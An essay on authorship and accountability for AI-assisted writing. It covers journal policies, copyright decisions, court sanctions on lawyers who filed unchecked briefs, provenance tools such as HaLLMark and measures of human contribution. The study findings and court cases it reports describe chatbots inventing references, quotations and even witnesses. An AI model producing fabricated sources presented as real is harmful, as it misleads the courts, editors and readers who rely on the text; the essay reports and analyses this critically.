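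In non-fiction, people already take authorship to include vouching for the text. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts the Romantic idea of the author as sole creator, which influenced English copyright law, with professional codes. Under the first principle of the American Society of Professional Journalists' code, members should take responsibility for the accuracy of their work. The Association for Computing Machinery expects all authors of a paper to take equal responsibility for it.

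### An author who writes nothing

In *Authorship Without Writing*, Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) argue that someone can be the author of a research paper even if a language model wrote the entire draft. They compare two invented professors. Smith gives her junior colleague Charlie a thesis, a rough structure and some citations. He writes a draft, she criticises it, and he revises it. She then checks the argument and the references, and adds her name as senior author. Jones does the same things, but works with a language model instead of a junior colleague.

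Smith counts as an author under the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which many research fields accept. An author must meet four criteria:

- contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to its data;
- draft the work or review it critically;
- approve the final version;
- agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work.

Smith meets the second criterion despite writing none of the text, because critical review counts as well as drafting. If Jones contributed exactly what Smith did, calling only Smith an author seems inconsistent.

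One could resist this conclusion by requiring every author to write some of the text, so that Smith would not count as an author. Hurshman and colleagues reply that this rule would take credit away from thousands of people who collected and interpreted data for a 2021 paper on COVID-19 vaccination, which had more than 15,000 authors. They accept that other fields may need stricter rules. Much of a poet's work is choosing the words, so someone who asked a model for a poem would have a weaker claim to be its author.

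One could also deny that Smith and Jones are alike, since Smith, for example, trains a junior researcher and Jones doesn't. Hurshman and colleagues think this may be a good reason to discourage people from working as Jones does, but it doesn't show that she contributed less to the paper.

A more important difference is that the human Charlie can answer for his own part, so Smith shares the responsibility with him, while Jones has all of it. Hurshman and colleagues conclude that Jones probably has to check her draft more closely than Smith does. They suggest that if she does, she may in some sense be more of an author than Smith.

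Their argument therefore covers fewer people than the paper's title might suggest. Someone who types a title into a chatbot and submits the result fails the first two criteria, because she has contributed little to the design and reviewed nothing. Jones also discloses what the model did. Hurshman and colleagues address who counts as an author and leave open whether researchers should work this way.

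### Can people vouch for what they don't understand?

Suppose a model writes the planner a drainage report with calculations she can't follow. She can still sign it and accept the blame if the pipes are too small. But her signature gives the town no reason to trust the calculations, because she can accept blame without knowing whether they are right. She needs evidence that the report is likely to be right before her signature can help readers decide whether to trust it.

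Taking responsibility for a paper can't require every author to understand all of it, because large research teams would then have no authors. *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (Levy, 2024) challenges the view that AI systems can't be authors because they can't take responsibility. As Hurshman and colleagues summarise Levy's argument, medical researchers divide their work so finely that even the senior author can't answer for all of it. A senior author may have to trust a statistician, for example.

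Hurshman and colleagues consider a weaker requirement, that some person must answer for each part. This seems right for the drainage report. The planner doesn't need to follow the calculations if an engineer checks them and is willing to say so. If the planner works alone with a model, nobody else can answer for the parts she doesn't understand.

Checking matters even when errors are rare. A 2023 study that Hurshman and colleagues cite found that ChatGPT got only 7% of its medical references right and made up 47% of them. Models that can search the web do much better. But suppose a model gets just one reference in a hundred wrong, and the errors are independent. A paper with 50 references would then contain at least one error with probability

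1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39.

An author who checked five of the references and found them all correct could easily miss it.

### What journals require

ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January. Under *Use of AI by Authors*, journals should require authors to disclose at submission whether they used AI, and to describe how in the cover letter and the paper. Authors can't list a chatbot as an author, because it can't be responsible for the work's accuracy, integrity and originality. Authors should review and edit what the chatbot produces. Editors may treat failure to disclose AI use as misconduct in some circumstances. Under *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, users should also name the tool and state what they used it for.

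Publishers and professional bodies have disagreed about what else writers should report. *The HaLLMark Effect* (Hoque, Shelton and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the policies of several such bodies as they stood that year, with two researchers coding them. Most policies didn't require writers to report help with spelling and grammar. The Association for Computational Linguistics wanted authors to acknowledge ideas from AI even if they used none of its wording. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, set a limit of 5% AI-generated text but didn't explain how to measure it.

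Udo Schuklenk, who has edited the journal *Bioethics* for 25 years, thinks editors should stop asking who wrote a manuscript. In *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026), he reports that some people now send him two or three article-length manuscripts a week. Some admit to using AI and others don't, and he has no reliable way to check. AI-text detectors are easy to fool and sometimes flag the work of people writing in a second language. He argues that journals need only a guarantor, a named person who vouches that the claims are accurate and the sources genuine, and who can be punished if they aren't.

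Schuklenk is right that a false reference does the same damage whoever wrote it. But naming a guarantor doesn't settle who deserves credit for an idea. Schuklenk leaves that question to funders and hiring committees, who usually know even less than editors about how a paper was produced. A guarantor would also be little use in an exam, where the teacher wants to know what the student can do.

### Copyright depends on origin

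The US Copyright Office registers works by human authors, so nobody can obtain copyright in a machine's text by promising to take responsibility for it. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) cites two of the Office's decisions. In 2022 the Office upheld its refusal to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture that the applicant said a computer had created on its own. In 2023 it cancelled the registration of *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with AI-generated images, and replaced it with one that covered the text and the arrangement but not the individual images.

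According to Hoque and colleagues, the Office's 2023 guidance let applicants disclose AI use in several ways, including a brief note, an acknowledgement, or an exact copy of the AI's output. Such policies expect writers to show that they had creative control. Xie and colleagues add that editing, selecting and arranging AI material may also count as creative work. The planner could therefore be fully accountable for a memo but own the copyright to only some of its passages.

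### Lawyers who blamed the tool

Courts have dealt with many people who signed AI-generated text without checking it. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, decided in September 2025, a California appeal court fined the lawyer Amir Mostafavi $10,000. Nearly all the quotations in his opening brief were fake. According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Mostafavi wrote first drafts himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, and used other AI programs to check the results for errors. He then filed the briefs without reading the enhanced versions.

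Mostafavi said he hadn't known that AI often invents legal sources and hadn't meant to deceive anyone. The judges accepted this but still fined him $10,000, holding that a lawyer must check a program's work as carefully as a law clerk's. Hurshman and colleagues make much the same comparison between a model and a junior author. The judges called the fine "conservative" and gave his honesty and remorse as reasons for keeping it low. The opposing lawyers apparently hadn't noticed the fake quotations until the court pointed them out.

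Other American courts have reasoned similarly. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* describes a brief with seven citations that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer said she hadn't intended to misrepresent anything, but the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied an objective standard that doesn't require a finding of bad faith. *Kattom v. Bondi* (2026) held that lawyers have the same duty to make sure their authorities are trustworthy whether or not they use AI.

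In February 2026 another federal appeal court, the Fifth Circuit, ordered the Dallas lawyer Heather Hersh to pay $2,500 in sanctions over a brief containing false citations. Legal Newsline reports that she first denied using AI, then said she had used it only to tidy her prose and that the false citations came from publicly available sources. The court found that AI had written "a substantial portion, if not all" of the brief, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer to Pay $2,500 in Sanctions Over AI-Written Brief* (2026). The court said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. It also noted that existing rules let judges punish lawyers for such briefs.

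Checking the citations alone may not be enough. In a New Mexico murder appeal, Stephen Aarons filed a brief he had prepared with ChatGPT. The brief contained testimony from four witnesses who didn't exist, attributed false testimony to three other people, and misrepresented two of the court's real decisions. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) reports that Aarons admitted signing it without verifying the facts or the law. The state's supreme court fined him $5,000 and referred him to its disciplinary board. A program that only looked up case names would have found both decisions and missed the invented witnesses.

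Penalties for AI errors in court filings vary widely. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two. The third had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports a harsher penalty in New York, where a judge ended a lawyer's case and ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI.

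### Why an honest mistake doesn't remove the duty to check

None of these courts had to decide whether a lawyer had forgotten which sentences came from a model. But their reasoning would cover such a case, because people can check a claim without knowing who wrote it. Mostafavi could have looked up every quotation without remembering which ones ChatGPT had produced. If the planner's memo gives the cost of a flood wall, she can compare it with the builder's estimate, whoever typed the number.

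Honest mistakes about who wrote what are a reason to check everything. If the planner's department told her to verify only the chatbot's contributions, she would skip the ones she had come to think of as hers. A duty to check the whole memo would cover those too.

It would be unfair to blame her for an involuntary lapse of memory, but she chose to sign the memo and knew that others would rely on it. FC facilitators were also sincere, yet a father spent 80 days in jail after officials acted on messages that nobody had properly tested.

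### Disclosure from memory

Bad memory affects disclosure more than it does checking, because the planner can't disclose that the chatbot suggested an idea if she remembers thinking of it herself.

Zindulka and colleagues point out that institutions often ask late which parts of a text AI wrote. A journal may introduce a disclosure rule after researchers have drafted their papers, and a court may ask months after a filing. The threat of penalties would discourage writers from lying, but it wouldn't help them remember which parts AI wrote.

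A researcher can probably remember using ChatGPT to shorten an abstract, which is roughly what the ICMJE wants to know. She is much less likely to remember which of its suggestions gave her the idea for her third experiment, which is what the computational linguists wanted authors to acknowledge. Journals that ask only how authors used a tool can reasonably rely on their memory, though the one-week experiment didn't test how well people remember having used a tool at all.

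For anything more detailed, Zindulka advises documenting the process from the outset, according to the University of Bayreuth. Documentation matters more with a chatbot than with a colleague. Zindulka and colleagues observe that two people who write together may each keep notes and can correct each other's memories, but a person who writes with a model has no partner who can do this.

### Keeping a record while writing

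The simplest record is a folder of saved chats and drafts. If the planner keeps hers, she can search for "resilient infrastructure" and see that it first appeared in the chatbot's list. The folder won't show what she had thought of before she opened the chat, or what she got from another program. Saved chats can also contain things she would rather not share, such as a complaint about her boss.

An edit history records when words entered or left a document. It can show that 300 words appeared in a single second, which suggests pasting, or that a writer spent an hour writing and rewriting a paragraph. It can't distinguish a sentence the writer composed from a chatbot's sentence that the writer retyped. It also exposes what writers normally keep private, including abandoned arguments and the hours they work.

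Researchers have already used saved histories to catch mistakes about authorship. Zindulka and colleagues cite studies of code repositories in which programmers often credited themselves with code they had copied.

HaLLMark, a system built by Hoque and colleagues, connects the two kinds of record. It places a text editor beside a chat window running GPT-4. When the writer pastes in text from GPT-4, the editor turns it orange and links it to the prompt that produced it. A timeline shows each prompt among the writer's own sentences, and a chart shows the percentage of the text that came from AI. HaLLMark also adds a short instruction to each prompt, asking for it to be labeled as a request for new text or for editing. In a test on 150 prompts, 96% of the labels were correct.

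Thirteen creative writers each wrote two stories, one with HaLLMark and one with an ordinary chat window, spending 20 minutes on each. Unaltered GPT-4 text made up an average of 3.5% of the stories written with HaLLMark and 13.7% of the others. On a seven-point scale, the writers rated HaLLMark 6.3 for helping them explain their use of AI to others and the ordinary window 3.1.

The drop from 13.7% to 3.5% may exaggerate how much less the writers relied on GPT-4. They sent about as many prompts with HaLLMark as without it. When a writer rewords orange text, the editor removes the colour and counts the new words as the writer's. One participant said that watching the percentage encouraged them to modify the machine's text. Such rewording could lower the percentage even when the idea still comes from GPT-4.

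This is a serious weakness for detecting misattributed authorship, because people seem most likely to claim an idea after they have worked on it. HaLLMark does let writers colour AI-influenced passages green, and they marked about 3% of their text this way, but writers can mark only the influence they notice. Hoque and colleagues tried to detect influence automatically and gave up because the results were unreliable. The original prompt and reply stay in the history, so someone who reread them could still find the idea.

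| Record | What it can show | What it can miss | What it may expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chats and drafts | Who first wrote down an idea in a conversation | Earlier thoughts and other programs | Private or confidential remarks |
| Edit history | When words appeared, and whether they arrived in a block | AI text that the writer retyped | Deleted passages and working hours |
| HaLLMark | Which pasted words came from which prompt | AI ideas that the writer reworded | Every prompt, and a percentage that is easy to misread |

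Two of the 13 writers had doubts about sharing HaLLMark's records. One expected readers to nitpick, and the other worried that they would reduce a story to a single number. Hoque and colleagues also worry that publishers could use the system for surveillance. They let writers edit the history and describe HaLLMark as a way for writers to measure their own compliance, not to enforce rules.

If a writer can edit the history of her exchanges with an AI, she can protect her privacy, but the history is poor evidence for anyone who doesn't already trust her. A history that nobody can alter would be better evidence but more intrusive. As a reasonable compromise, the writer could keep the full record and show only the parts that someone has a good reason to ask about. For example, if a colleague asks where the mention of a pumping station in a planner's AI-assisted text came from, she can show him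 that exchange without showing her complaint about her boss.

### Measuring the user's share

Xie and colleagues propose a more general measure than counting pasted words. They ask how much of the information in a finished text came from what the user typed. In information theory, an improbable text carries more information than a predictable one. If a model would produce a text *y* with probability *p*(*y*), the text carries

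*I*(*y*) = −log₂ *p*(*y*)

bits of information, so that each halving of the probability adds one bit. Once the model has the user's input *x*, the text usually becomes more probable, and only *I*(*y*|*x*) bits remain unexplained. The user's share is

*φ* = (*I*(*y*) − *I*(*y*|*x*)) / *I*(*y*).

Suppose the finished sentence is "Start with Mill Lane, which floods first". Without any input, the model would write it with a probability of 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, so it carries 40 bits. If the planner typed "say we should begin with Mill Lane because it floods first", the probability might rise to 1 in 2¹⁰, leaving 10 bits unexplained. Her share would be (40 − 10) / 40 = 75%. If she typed only "write a sentence about where to start", the probability might be 1 in 2³⁶, and her share would be (40 − 36) / 40 = 10%.

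To test the measure, Xie and colleagues gave models a full text to polish, a summary to expand, or just a title or subject. They used scientific abstracts, news articles, patents and poems. As expected, the user's share fell as the input became less informative. In real ChatGPT conversations, one request to edit a text scored 92.86% and one request for creative writing scored 16.14%. Companies don't usually publish the probabilities behind their chatbots' replies, but the measure also showed the expected pattern when calculated with another model's probabilities.

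People also compared 1,500 pairs of examples and said which had the larger human contribution. Their judgements matched the measure 95.93% of the time, but the researchers included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 10 percentage points, which made agreement easier. Most disagreements were in pairs less than 20 points apart, so the measure may be least reliable in close cases, where people would most need help.

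Xie and colleagues warn against treating the share as a measure of creativity, originality or authorship. The planner could paste in a colleague's report, ask the model to polish it, and get a very high share for work she hadn't done. She could also type "reject the flood wall" and decide what a thousand-word memo recommends, yet account for very little of its information. If she chose the best of five drafts, her choice wouldn't raise her share, because the formula counts only her input.

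A large share can even be a bad sign. If she tells the chatbot she is sure the drains are to blame and it repeats this, her share will be high because the reply is easy to predict from her prompt. The measure would correctly attribute the opinion to her, but the opinion might still be wrong.

The share of a text that a person contributed also doesn't determine who is responsible for it. Mostafavi wrote the first drafts of his briefs, so he might have scored well on a measure of contribution, but he still had to answer for every quotation. Likewise, the planner is responsible for the whole of a memo she signs, even if she contributed only 10% of it.

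### A blind test for co-writing

Records and formulas both start from what the writer typed, which may have come from somewhere else. A blind authorship test avoids this problem because the experimenter decides in advance what each party knows. The test could be adapted to co-writing as follows.

Researchers would invent a town and write 40 facts about it, so that neither the writers nor the model already knew them. Ten facts would go only to the writer, ten only to the model in a file it could draw on, ten to both, and ten to neither. Each writer would then produce a memo with the model's help, and judges who didn't know who had received which facts would count the facts in it. A week later, the writers would say where each fact had come from. Different writers would get different sets, in case some facts were more interesting than others.

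The results for one writer might look like this:

| Who received the facts | Facts in the memo (out of 10) | Facts she later calls her own |
|---|---|---|
| Only the writer | 7 | 6 |
| Only the model | 5 | 3 |
| Both | 8 | – |
| Neither | 0 | – |

Twelve facts in this invented memo came from a single known source, and the model supplied five of them, or about 42%. The writer later claimed three of the model's facts as her own and said one of her own was not hers. If any facts from the last row had appeared, they would have shown that people could guess them. The facts given to both parties show how often a fact gets into the memo when both have it.

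This would improve on the one-week memory experiment, in which a writer could have had an idea before asking the chatbot to word it. Here the researchers would know which facts she had. If she typed one into the chat and the model repeated it in better prose, the fact would still count as hers. The researchers would also need to save the chat to see whether she had read the model's facts before they went into the memo.

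Ideas are harder to assign than facts, but researchers could give the writer and the model evidence for different conclusions. The writer's file might suggest that blocked drains caused the flooding, and the model's file that the new car park did. If most writers using the model blamed the car park in their memos, while most writers without it blamed the drains, the model's evidence would explain the difference. Asking the writers afterwards what had convinced them would show whether they knew its influence.

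Researchers could use the same design to test whether people check what they sign. They could put a wrong price for the flood wall in the model's file and leave the builder's estimate on the writer's desk. A writer who compared the two would catch the error even if she had forgotten where the price in her memo came from. Half the writers could sign a statement that they had verified every figure, and the other half could hand in their memos without one. If both groups missed the wrong price equally often, readers would know from the signature whom to blame but would have no extra reason to trust the memo.
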